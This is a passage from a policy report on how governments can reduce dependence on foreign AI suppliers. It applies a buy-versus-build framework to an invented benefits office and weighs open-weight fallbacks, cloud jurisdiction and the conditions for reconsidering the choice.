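| Partner-operated cloud, such as France's S3NS and Bleu | A local company | The underlying technology |
| Disconnected cloud | Cleared local staff, inside a secure site | The technology and its updates |

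Microsoft and Amazon promise to go to court to fight any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an admission that the extra controls don't remove American jurisdiction. Keeping data in Frankfurt would not have helped a customer of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because the order concerned the supply of the model.

Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author consults for Google. The survey's central finding goes against those companies' marketing, which makes it more credible. Its advice that governments should accept some dependence on American suppliers suits the companies better. The survey also relies on public announcements, so it covers what vendors promise and how their products are built, but doesn't measure how a country's dependence changed after it bought one.

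Advocates of public models can reasonably reply that the finding mainly concerns products that leave a foreign company in charge of the model or the cloud. Ticino owns the machines that run its translation tool and has the weights, the code and the training data, so no supplier can suddenly switch the tool off. If chip exports to Switzerland stopped, the canton could not expand the service and would eventually be unable to replace worn-out machines, but it would have years to prepare. If the benefits office lost a closed model with no fallback, it would have about a day before a backlog started. Moving the dependence from the model to the chips is therefore an improvement, even though the state still depends on an American company.

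Meinhardt and colleagues largely agree, since they recommend open models to meaningfully reduce dependence on model vendors. That approach doesn't help a government that buys a "sovereign" package built around a closed model.

### Applying the framework to the benefits office

*Buy versus Build an LLM* sorts a government's options by how much control they give. A government can buy access or a dedicated instance, combine a purchased model with its own data or a local partner, or build by adapting an open-weight model or training one from scratch. The framework then compares these options from seven perspectives. For the invented benefits office, the options compare roughly as follows.

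| Perspective | What it means for the office | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | A foreign order could stop the tool, and the office has no fallback | Adapting an open-weight model |
| Privacy and security | Claim files contain medical evidence | A dedicated instance or its own machines |
| Cost | 480,000 claims a year is too few to pay for training | Buying |
| Economic development | A matter for the government, not the office | Neither |
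| Skills and resources | The office has claims officials and no model developers | Buying, or sharing a central team |
| National fit | Benefits law is local, but the prompt can contain the rules | Buying, unless claimants use poorly covered languages |
| Change over time | Open models are improving and prices may change | A decision the office can reverse |

The framework doesn't weight its rows, so two governments could fill in the same table and reach opposite decisions. It comes partly from people who built Apertus and SEA-LION, although they advise most governments with limited resources to adapt an existing model instead of training one.

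The office's best choice is probably still to buy a model for everyday use and keep an open-weight model as a fallback, sharing the cost of adapting the fallback with other offices if it can. Judging by SEA-LION, the chip time for this would be cheap, but good training examples would be harder to find. If the office trained the model on its past decisions without checking them, the model would learn its officials' mistakes along with their judgement.

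Lu and colleagues also recommend agreeing in advance on events that would reopen the decision. The office could choose three:

- the vendor's price rises above £0.75 a claim, which is what the office would pay to run its own server
- an open-weight or public model comes within one percentage point of the closed model's accuracy on the office's own claims
- the vendor announces that it will retire the model

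The easiest time to reconsider using a proprietary model is when the vendor retires it, because the office has to judge past claims by hand anyway to check the successor. Once officials have agreed on the right answers, running the same claims through Apertus or another public model takes little extra work.
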